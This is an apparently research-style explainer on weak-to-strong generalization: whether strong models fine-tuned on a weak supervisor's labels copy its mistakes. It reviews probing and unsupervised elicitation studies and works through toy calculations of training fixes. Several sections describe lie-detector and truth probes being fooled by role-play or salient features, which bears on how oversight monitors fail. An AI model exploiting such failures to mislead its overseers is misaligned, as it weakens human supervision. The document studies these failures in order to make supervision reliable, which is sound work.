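Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller models, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. They cite earlier work in which networks struggled to reproduce another network's predictions even when they had enough capacity to do so. The research group EleutherAI describes the same idea in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but the student's initial leaning towards the truth is strong enough to outweigh that evidence. On this account,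 the student would learn the supervisor's rule if it were trained on enough labels from the same supervisor.

The course of training supports this account. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-model data often rose at first and then fell, before the student had seen every training example once. The student was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes on new examples, not memorizing individual labels, since it had seen each label at most once. On the language tasks, the student's PGR peaked 15 percentage points above its value at the end of training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which derives upper and lower bounds on the student's classification error, also warns that excessive training makes the student overfit the weak labels.

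There is a problem with treating the trend in size as a trend in copying. On a two-way question, a student that disagrees with a mistaken supervisor is correct, so a student that knows more will repeat fewer mistakes even if the labels influence it just as much. Imagine 100 questions that the supervisor gets wrong:

| Student | Mistakes repeated after weak labels | Mistakes repeated after clean labels | Difference |
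|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Large | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The large student repeats fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, but the weak labels cause more of the ones it does repeat. The 2023 finding is good evidence that larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors, but weaker evidence that they are less prone to imitation. Settling that would require comparing the student with a clean-label model at each size.

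Later results partly agree with the 2023 findings. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), a comparison of training methods, found that agreement under ordinary training fell only from 0.90 for small students to 0.87 for large ones. With bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, it fell from 0.88 to 0.75. These figures cover all questions, including those the supervisor got right, so lower agreement alone does not show that the students corrected more mistakes. At an agreement of 0.75, a student could be up to 25 percentage points more or less accurate than its supervisor.

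EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. Linear heads trained on the weak labels, with Llama's middle-layer activations frozen, did much worse. They gave poor results on many datasets and beat the fine-tuned student only occasionally. A perfect copy of the supervisor would have a PGR of 0, so copying does not fully explain a PGR well below 0. A head with such a low PGR is worse than its supervisor, which suggests that it could express neither the truth nor the supervisor's answers well, or that it had too little data to find them.

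In Goel and colleagues' experiments, supervisors averaged 79.2% accuracy, students 82.5% and strong models trained on correct labels 86.3%, so students closed about 46% of the average gap between supervisors and those strong models. Students improved more on tasks where their initial mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between overlap and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Unlike agreement after training, this overlap can be measured before the student is trained.

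PGR cannot replace these measurements, because students with the same PGR can differ widely in how often they copy their supervisor. In newer experiments by Wen and colleagues with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, most of the standard methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2 on chat, mathematics and coding tasks. If the supervisor scores 70% and the ceiling is 85%, that PGR puts the student at 73%. The student might repeat 90% of the supervisor's mistakes and make no new ones, in which case the two would agree on 97% of answers. It might instead repeat none of them and make almost as many of its own, which would reduce agreement to 43%.

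### When the supervisor is easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision, because future models will probably predict what people think and say far better than their students predicted a smaller model's mistakes. A model trained on human labels might then easily reproduce the answers a person would give. The researchers suggest checking this by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. The supervisors in the experiments above are small models or artificial rules, so the results apply to human supervision only by analogy.

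Human-labelled benchmarks alone do not remove the difficulty. In the reward-model experiments, the "correct" answers were people's preferences. If most raters preferred a response because it was long, a student that learned to prefer long responses would score as more accurate. Detecting copying from people requires clean labels from a source that does not share the raters' mistakes.

Goel and colleagues grouped 130 language models by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, then compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. This is consistent with the finding that larger students repeat fewer of a small supervisor's mistakes, because Goel and colleagues compared models that were about equally capable. But if supervisors and students improve together, their mistakes may overlap more, leaving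 fewer supervisor errors that the student can correct.

Burns and colleagues also tested an extreme case in which the weak supervisor was easy to imitate. To every prompt, they added the supervisor's answer and asked the student what it thought, so the student could fit the labels by copying a word from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003, and adding the confidence loss raised it only to 0.046 ± 0.108.

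The tasks and the supervisor's accuracy were unchanged, so the collapse is strong evidence that the 2023 gains depended on the supervisor's answers being hard to predict. However, the verdict in the prompt is an unusually clear signal of the supervisor's answer. Without it, a student would have to infer that answer from the question, and how much the student copied would depend on how well its representation already encoded the answer.

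## Whether language models encode what someone else would answer

A student can copy a supervisor whose answer is not in the prompt only if its representation already encodes something close to that answer. Researchers have looked for such encodings in experiments where they control what someone else would say, using fictional characters, historical figures and invented annotators. These experiments bear on three questions:

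- Can a linear head read another agent's answer from the activations?
- Does it use a different direction from the one that gives the true answer?
- Which of the two answers does a given training method find?

A network may encode a character's mistakes along their own direction, and training may still find the truth.

### Beliefs of fictional and historical characters

Psychologists use stories in which a character misses an important event to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave such stories to Mistral-7B, a small open language model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains. The researchers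 trained linear heads to detect whether the statement is true and, separately, whether Noor would believe it.

Each linear head used the activations of one attention unit, a component that moves information between words. Linear heads on many units outside the earliest layers could predict whether the statement was true. Most could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a group of units in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

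Noor's answer depends on both the facts of the story and what she saw. Let t be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let v be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she did not. Her answer is t × v. If the four combinations are equally common and a network stores only t and v, a linear head can be right at most 75% of the time. For the same reason, a linear head could not copy the supervisor who ignores "not" when the network stored only truth and negation. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that some units had already combined what happened with what Noor saw.

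Mistral often failed to use this information. On two-choice questions about a character's false belief, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues shifted its activations along a direction for "true to the character but false in fact", accuracy rose to 66%, while a random direction left it at 33%. A linear head trained on Noor's answers could have used the encoding whether or not Mistral used it in its own answers.

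*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar encodings in models that process images and video as well as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that these encodings are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. If so, stronger student models may copy people more easily. But the stories used to test for these encodings state what the character saw, whereas a weak supervisor's labels don't come with a description of what the supervisor saw.

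Historical figures are closer to a supervisor with mistaken beliefs, because the model has to supply the beliefs itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied 10 historical figures and 5 generic characters from past eras. The paper compared falsehoods that a figure would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. In Llama-3.3-70B, the direction that separates the two kinds of falsehood was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

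These statements are all false, so a head that separates the ones Darwin would accept from the ones he would reject detects his errors, at least on false statements. This matters for copying because adding that signal to the truth direction would move a student towards Darwin's answers. The cosine shows only that the two heads use different features. It doesn't measure how accurate either head is, and even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

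Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a model can play a character without much change in its truth readings. On a scale where each model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers raised falsehoods the character would have accepted by only 0.05. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, which makes models misbehave broadly, raised falsehoods that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine of about 0.58 with the original. Evidence about a frozen representation may therefore not apply to a student whose whole network changes during training.

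### Models fine-tuned to give Bob's answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets to make 96 "quirky" models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a plausible but unreliable rule when it contained Bob.

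| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the result is the true sum with its first digit increased by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's most populous city |
| Is this product review positive? | Yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this the author of the book? | Yes if the first name is right |

The team then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to output, so a probe could learn to read either, and the test on Bob's prompts shows which it learned.

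Heads on middle layers usually kept giving the true answer when the model itself output Bob's. Heads on later layers were less predictable, and some followed the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer whose head achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance when tested on the kind of prompt it was trained on. They could apply this rule without any examples of Bob's mistakes.

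They scored each head by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example whose correct answer is yes above one whose correct answer is no. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. They then calculated PGR, using heads trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts as the floor and heads trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts as the ceiling. The best method, which appended each possible answer to the question and gave the head both sets of activations, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC.

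A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Heads trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts recovered 98.4%, so the truth remained almost fully decodable while the model gave wrong answers.

These results are encouraging, but they come from heads trained on correct labels, and the opposite experiment is closer to weak supervision. When Mallen and colleagues trained heads on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and moved them to Alice's prompts, the heads did not switch to the correct answers that the model was now giving. The team takes this and the results for Alice's labels as evidence that the network represents knowledge independently of the name in the prompt.

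The floor scores came from heads trained on Bob's labels at the final layer. Their AUROC for the truth was only 0.26 on addition and 0.21 on multiplication, so they mostly ranked wrong results above correct ones. On the capitals questions they scored 0.85. Mallen and colleagues think the gap on that dataset is small because the models had difficulty learning Bob's errors. Some mistakes were also harder to learn than others in the 2023 experiments on weak supervision.

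Fine-tuning put Bob's answers into these models, so it is expected that the models encode them. The fine-tuning also changed the weights only slightly, and the models did not have to encode many other people's answers alongside Bob's. The researchers doubt that an ordinary model represents what Jennifer Aniston knows in most contexts, because its activations have limited capacity. The same is probably true of what a particular human rater knows.

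### A consistency test that another person's opinion can pass

Some methods look for the truth without labels, so they cannot learn a supervisor's mistakes from them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced one called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that an answer and its opposite cannot both be right, and on the claim that few other features in a language model have this property.

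For each question, the method creates two texts, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". It first removes the average difference between the two groups, so that a head cannot simply read which word came last. A linear head followed by an S-shaped function then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Training minimizes the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (min(p⁺, p⁻))²

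The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the head from giving 0.5 to everything, because it is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not the only property that minimizes this loss. For any yes-or-no property of the question, let H be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. If p⁺ = H and p⁻ = 1 − H, the first term is (H − H)² = 0 and the second is zero because either H or 1 − H is zero, so the loss is at its minimum.

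Suppose the question is whether a film review is positive, and the prompt includes Alice's opinion. A head that reads only Alice's opinion gets the same value from both texts, so its loss is high. But a head that reads whether the final answer agrees with Alice gets opposite values, so its loss can reach zero even if Alice is wrong. The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear head can compute this agreement or that training will produce such a head. Both depend on the network and on how prominently it encodes each feature.

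Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each film review at random. Contrast-consistent search then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Two standard ways of finding structure in unlabelled data did the same: clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance. A head trained on correct labels still predicted the review's sentiment well, so the true answer remained decodable. The same thing happened when they ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, so the distracting feature need not involve anyone's beliefs.

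Alice's opinion is explicit in these prompts, but another experiment made the model infer it. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion on the final text. Almost half of the heads from contrast-consistent search, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave her wrong answer about companies, while the others gave the right one. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct answer. These methods can therefore pick up an inferred opinion instead of the truth, but in this case they did so less than with an explicit opinion.

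Farquhar and colleagues note that their heads may not track Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a head could just be detecting whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the text. Such a head behaves like a human simulator on these prompts but would be useless without Alice's stated opinion. The researchers still expect more powerful models to represent the beliefs of many political groups and cultures.

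Results were more favourable with the quirky models. After training on Alice's prompts, contrast-consistent search recovered 66% of the gap on Bob's prompts and rarely followed Bob's answers. On Bob's hardest questions, it recovered 54% after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% after training on all the examples. Unlike Alice's opinion in the film experiment, Bob's answer did not appear in the prompt, which may explain some of the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

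### Which feature wins when the prompt asks for the truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on the version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained to follow instructions. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the task was to identify the correct one. They then added to the prompt "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

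A method that always followed the professor would be right half the time. A method that scored 80% without the professor would drop to 70% if it followed the professor on a third of the problems. The team compared the professor's answer with two less meaningful changes, each made to one randomly chosen solution in the pair.

| Feature added at random | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
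| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The methods included

- asking the model directly
- giving it examples labelled with its own earlier predictions
- contrast-consistent search
- PCA
- a linear head trained on correct answers to simple number comparisons

Canavan and colleagues also tried ensembles and combinations of these, which helped only sometimes. They suggest that the professor's agreement did the most damage because it is the most salient feature to the model. The head trained on number comparisons had only correct training labels, but correct labels from a simpler task don't necessarily stop a head from responding to someone's opinion on a harder one.

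Another experiment tested naturally occurring features using LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated, so a method cannot do well on one by predicting the other. When the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, every method matched the stance labels better than the factual ones. When the prompt was about whether it was factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles still matched the stance labels better.

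On online comments, most methods showed a similar preference for toxicity, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. In another test, on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. Their summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that the method that reuses the model's own predictions classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, matching one political group's point of view without any supervisor.

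These results are strong evidence that salience affects which answer a method finds, but they do not measure the effect of weak labels. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the methods designed for weak supervision. Political stance is also not the same as a supervisor's answer, though a supervisor who trusts one side's claims would make mistakes that a direction encoding political stance could reproduce.

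### Correct labels that leave the choice open

Heads trained on correct labels can also respond to someone else's beliefs if those beliefs match the truth in the training examples. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked whether probes for truth and lying follow a model's usual answer or the answer of a character it is playing. They had three models answer questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only answers that were correct for the assistant and wrong for the character.

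Many earlier probes seemed to work when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but a probe could succeed there just by recognizing the character's prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also told the model about characters who privately held a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without asking the model to express it. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

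| Training examples for the head | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Private false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| The same kinds of statement, plus answers that contradict an instruction to be wrong | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

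The probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" almost always ranked the truth above the private false belief, but it ranked the character's answer higher when both answers followed the character's prompt. A failure on role-play therefore doesn't prove that a head reads the character's beliefs, since the character's answer is also the more likely one in that context and the one that follows the instructions.

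Von Klinski and colleagues found it particularly common for probes to detect instruction-following instead of truth. On a test they built where the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. Their own probe avoided this because its training examples included correct answers that violated instructions. On the role-play tests, it scored at least 0.90 for all three models. But the researchers had correct labels and knew which confusions to look for, and they expect others exist.

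### From a named character to the actual supervisor

In most of these experiments, the prompt names the person whose answer matters or describes what they believe. That can make the answer much easier to decode, as when Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in every prompt and the student's gains almost vanished. It can also change how the model represents truth. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which two language models conversed and one model's assertion shifted the other's linear representation of whether a claim was true. But the input usually doesn't mention a weak supervisor, so the student may represent only general features, such as whether a claim is a popular misconception, and these may or may not be enough to predict the supervisor's answers.

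Even if a head can read some of the supervisor's answers, training on weak labels may not make the student repeat them. Suppose that true and false answers are equally common and the supervisor is right 90% of the time. One coordinate of the representation gives the true answer, and another gives the supervisor's answer with random errors 20% of the time. Least squares on the supervisor's labels puts a weight of about 0.67 on the truth and 0.28 on the imperfect reading. The truth has the larger weight, so all the student's yes-or-no answers are correct.

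If the reading is wrong only 5% of the time, the weights become about 0.32 and 0.67, and the student follows the reading whenever it differs from the truth. In this example, the switch occurs when the reading matches more of the supervisor's labels than the truth does. A more accurate supervisor is harder to copy, since the representation has to encode its answers more precisely. A reading with just over 80% accuracy, like that of the best attention units for Noor's belief, would not be accurate enough for the student to copy a supervisor who is right 90% of the time.

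Neither contrast-consistent search nor the heads trained on Alice's prompts used wrong labels. Training a student on a supervisor's wrong labels rewards it for copying the supervisor, so the student might learn a direction that those methods would miss.

A more direct test would train heads on a real supervisor's labels, use prompts that don't mention the supervisor, and count how many of the supervisor's mistakes the heads repeat on new questions. The SciQ experiment came close, but its supervisors used the student's own coordinates, which guaranteed that a direction simulating the supervisor existed.

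## Training choices that can make the head follow the truth

If some linear head reproduces the supervisor's answers, plain least squares will produce such a head. The same labels could come from a flawed supervisor or a perfect one, so a training method that does better than least squares must rely on an extra assumption or more information. A small example shows what the main methods assume and when they fail.

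Let y be the correct answer and s the supervisor's answer, each +1 or −1. They agree on 80% of inputs, so the average of y × s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The representation has two coordinates:

h = (c × y, s)

The salience of the truth, c, is how strongly the network encodes the truth y compared with the supervisor's answer s. Every linear head outputs a × y + b × s for some a and b. On inputs where y and s disagree, the output has the sign of y if a > b and the sign of s if b > a. Least squares on the weak labels gives a = 0 and b = 1 for any c.

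### Penalizing large weights

Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average squared error. The weight on the first coordinate is a/c, so training minimizes

average of (ay + bs − s)² + λ × (a²/c² + b²)

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives

a × (1 + λ/c²) = 0.6 × (1 − b)

b × (1 + λ) = 1 − 0.6a

and solving these gives

a/b = 0.6λ / (0.64 + λ/c²)

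The head follows the truth on disagreements when this ratio exceeds 1. That requires c² to be larger than 1/0.6, or c above about 1.29, and it also requires

λ > 0.64c² / (0.6c² − 1)

| Salience of the truth, c | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | No penalty works |
| 2 | λ above 1.83 |
| 3 | λ above 1.31 |
| Very large | λ above 1.07 |

These are strong penalties. With c = 3 and λ = 2, the head outputs 0.36y + 0.26s, which has the correct sign on every input but a size of only 0.10 on disagreements. A less accurate supervisor also makes the condition harder to meet. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, c must exceed 2.24. Like the complexity penalties proposed for eliciting latent knowledge, this one favours whichever answer can be read out with the smaller penalty.

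Agreement with the supervisor on fresh inputs shows whether the penalty has any effect. In the example, agreement is 100% while the head follows s and 80% once it follows y. If agreement stays near 100% as λ increases, the supervisor's answer is probably too salient for this method. But a fall in agreement shows only that the head no longer follows the supervisor's answers. Suppose the representation encoded a different feature, z, instead of y, and z matched the supervisor on 80% of inputs, with mismatches independent of the supervisor's mistakes. The calculation would be identical, and agreement would again fall to 80%. But z would match the truth on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of inputs, so the penalty would have made the student worse than its supervisor.

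Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify two ways in which a ridge penalty can help. If the supervisor was trained with too small a penalty, a larger one for the student can compensate. The student's penalty can also treat directions differently, in a way that suits the task better. In the example, penalizing only the weight on s makes the head follow the truth for any c above zero, provided that λ exceeds 1.07. But choosing such a penalty requires knowing which coordinate holds the supervisor's answer. The case for a larger penalty assumes that the supervisor's errors come from overfitting its own training data, which is not true of a rater's misconception.

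Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger penalties on large weights, from restricting fine-tuning to small, low-rank changes in the weights, or from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They note that their students were already bad at imitating the weak labels, and that such methods could matter more where imitation is easy. Adding random noise to the weak labels did not help in the end either. The ridge example suggests this is because random flips only shrink a and b by the same factor, which leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged.

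### Stopping early or using fewer labels

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights similarly favors salient directions. At the start of training, the growth rates of a and b are in the ratio 0.6c² to 1, so the head begins by following the truth if c exceeds 1.29, the same threshold as before. With c = 2 or c = 3, it keeps following the truth while the training loss falls from 1 to about 0.24. After that, b overtakes a and the head copies the supervisor, so its agreement with the supervisor on fresh inputs jumps from 80% to 100%.

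*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses early stopping in a setting that Medvedev and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both models are networks with fixed random features, and training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has a limited number of features and uses them as well as possible, so all its error comes from having too few. The student has infinitely many, and without early stopping it reproduces the supervisor. Training fits the student's most strongly encoded directions first. In the favourable cases, the truth lies in those directions, while much of the supervisor's error lies in weaker ones that the student has barely begun to fit when training stops.

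Their analysis also shows a limit on how much the student can improve on its supervisor. If the average square of the truth is 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's error, no matter when training stops. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 therefore cannot produce a student with an error below 0.01. For some targets, the student reaches this limit, although the proof for the standard ReLU network relies on an unproven approximation. When the truth has several components that the student learns at different speeds, there may be no single stopping time that suits all of them.

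Other theories attribute the supervisor's error to different causes. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, the student filters out noise left over from the supervisor's optimization. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study image-like inputs that contain an easy clue to the label, a hard clue or both. The supervisor cannot use the hard clues, so its labels are guesses on inputs that contain only those. With plenty of data, the student learns the hard clues from inputs that contain both. Early in training, its test error is near zero even though it still disagrees with many weak labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label raised its test error close to the supervisor's.

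Limiting the number of weak labels can also work. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) consider a supervisor and a student with the same features, both trained to fit their data exactly with no penalty. The supervisor's error comes from noise in its own labelled examples. The student does better than the supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls in an intermediate range, which can split into two separate intervals, because the student learns too little from too few labels and inherits the noise from too many. They also cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

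In the two-coordinate example, the student recovers s exactly if its training data contain at least one input where y and s agree and one where they disagree. With ten labels, the chance that y and s agree on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A small training set can therefore protect the student only if it happens to contain none of the supervisor's mistakes.

Choosing when to stop training is difficult without correct labels. On the language tasks of Burns and colleagues, stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked gave a PGR 10 percentage points lower than stopping when true accuracy peaked. This gap is expected, because in the failing case agreement with the supervisor is highest when the student copies every mistake.

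These methods all depend on salience, so making the truth more salient before training on weak labels may also help. Burns and colleagues tried this on the reward-model data by first fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations, without preference labels. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. They caution that some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the text itself may have revealed something about quality. Text written by people who share the supervisor's mistakes could also make those mistakes more salient.

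### Training only where the supervisor is right

If we could discard every wrong label, y and s would be equal on all the remaining inputs, and any head with a + b = 1 would fit them perfectly. Among these heads, gradient descent from zero selects the one with the smallest weights, which minimizes a²/c² + b². The result is

a = c²/(1 + c²), b = 1/(1 + c²)

This head follows the truth if and only if c is greater than 1. If c is below 1, the student repeats all the supervisor's mistakes even though every label it trained on was correct.

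Most filters let some wrong labels through. The table shows the ridge penalty needed when that happens, assuming the remaining mistakes are otherwise like those in the original data.

| Share of wrong labels after filtering | Salience c must exceed | Penalty λ must exceed, if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no filtering) | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 |

Filtering therefore helps a lot even when it is imperfect, as long as the truth is the more salient answer. The practical problem is finding the wrong labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the weak model was most confident. Its confidence usually predicted its accuracy well, but filtering helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and no longer helped at 70–80%. Filtering left the students with far fewer examples and probably removed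 the hard ones. A human rater's confidence could be a less reliable filter, since people are often sure of their misconceptions.

Training on easy questions is another form of filtering, because the supervisor is more likely to know the answers. Burns and colleagues tested this in chess by fine-tuning models on the correct moves for easy puzzles only. These models beat the original ones on the whole test set but were no better or slightly worse on the hardest puzzles. On the language tasks, accuracy generally rose as the training data included harder questions, though large models trained on easy ones often did well. So a model trained on easy questions can fail to learn the harder task even when all the labels are correct.

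The inputs that the filter removed can be used to check whether the student is copying the supervisor. If the supervisor is right on about half of them, a student that follows the truth should agree with the supervisor on about half. Agreement near 100% suggests that the student has learned to predict the supervisor's answers, although it could also mean that the filter mostly discarded correct labels.

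### Removing the supervisor's answer from the representation

One could instead delete the coordinate that holds s. That leaves c × y, and least squares on the weak labels then gives the head 0.6y, which is right on every input for any c above zero. But this works only because the two answers have separate coordinates. Suppose instead that

h = (y + 2s, s)

Weights (1, −2) give the truth, and weights (0, 1) give the supervisor's answer. If we delete the second coordinate, the remaining one, y + 2s, always has the sign of s. The trained head still copies the supervisor, and now no linear head can recover the truth.

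A more thorough method removes everything that linearly predicts s. To do this, we subtract from each coordinate its best prediction from s. In the original example, the second coordinate disappears and the first becomes c × (y − 0.6s). The average of (y − 0.6s) × s is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so a head with weight w on what remains has a training loss of

1 + 0.64c²w²

The weak labels now carry no linear training signal, so the minimum is at w = 0, where the head always outputs zero. The same happens in any representation, because if no coordinate linearly predicts the labels, no weighted sum of coordinates does either.

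The truth can still be recovered from the remaining quantity, y − 0.6s, which equals 0.4y when the supervisor is right and 1.6y when it is wrong, so its sign is always correct. But training on the weak labels can no longer find this quantity, or even distinguish it from its negative. The supervisor's answers are useful because they usually match the truth, so removing everything that predicts them also removes what the model could learn from them. After complete removal, training therefore needs another source of information, such as clean labels.

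Canavan and colleagues tested a related method called Cluster-Norm, which groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately to weaken distracting features. On mathematics problems that mentioned a professor's answer, it did not appreciably improve contrast-consistent search or PCA.

How removal has failed is usually clear from training. If the student still agrees with the supervisor on nearly every new input, the supervisor's answer is still encoded in other coordinates. If the loss stays at the level of a head that always outputs zero, the removal has also erased the training signal.

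### Rewarding the student's own confident answers

Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement on the language tasks by giving the student's own answers a share of the training target. They used cross-entropy, but in terms of +1 and −1 the target for each input is roughly

(1 − α) × supervisor's answer + α × student's current yes-or-no answer

The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest student trained on labels from the smallest supervisor, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made students repeat fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few settings, students agreed with the supervisor less often than they were correct, which means they repeated fewer than half of its mistakes.

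In the two-coordinate example, suppose the student follows the truth when α reaches its full value. The target is then αy + (1 − α)s, which a linear head can fit exactly. If α is 0.75, the head becomes 0.75y + 0.25s and continues to follow the truth. But if the student already follows the supervisor, the target is (1 − α)s + αs = s, and the confidence loss changes nothing. The student can therefore keep following either one, depending on which it follows early in training. If the student starts from zero weights, this again depends on whether c is above 1.29 and whether α rises before the head has switched to s.

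The method assumes that the student's early answers are better than the labels they overrule. This assumption can fail when a wrong feature is salient. If the student initially relies on the feature z from earlier instead of the truth, the confidence loss will entrench that reliance, and the student's accuracy will be 68%. Canavan and colleagues did not test confidence losses, but they point out that these losses resemble the unsupervised methods that often picked up political stance or toxicity instead of the truth.

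Burns and colleagues found that the method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It sometimes reduced accuracy when the two models were close in size or when larger models did worse on a task even with correct labels, and it barely helped when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer. Their version set the threshold for "yes" so that half of each batch fell above it, which suits balanced data. For other data, they recommend estimating the proportion of "yes" answers from the weak labels, which could introduce another of the supervisor's biases.

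Low agreement with the supervisor doesn't show that the confidence loss has worked, because a student that follows z disagrees with the supervisor as often as one that follows the truth. A few clean labels on examples where the student and supervisor disagree will distinguish the two cases, since a student that follows z is right on only 20% of those examples and one that follows the truth is right on all of them.

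### Adding clean labels

Clean labels supply the information that the other methods have to assume. Suppose we have two candidate heads, know that one is correct, and see that they disagree on 20% of inputs. If we label n random inputs, the chance that the heads disagree on at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at n = 14. If the heads disagree on only 1% of inputs, reaching 95% takes 299 labels. But we can find disagreements without labels by running both heads on new inputs, and one clean label on an input where they disagree is then enough to identify the correct head.

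So few clean labels are enough only if one of the two candidate heads is correct. If neither is, a clean label may eliminate one and leave the other, whose errors will show up on further clean labels. If a head makes no mistakes on 59 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%.

Adding clean labels to the weak ones often does very little unless the clean labels get more weight. With 10,000 weak labels, y and s disagree on about 2,000 of the inputs. A random set of 100 clean labels includes about 20 of these disagreements, so each clean label needs more than 100 times the weight of a weak one before the head follows the truth. If all 100 clean labels are on disagreements, just over 20 times the weight is enough.

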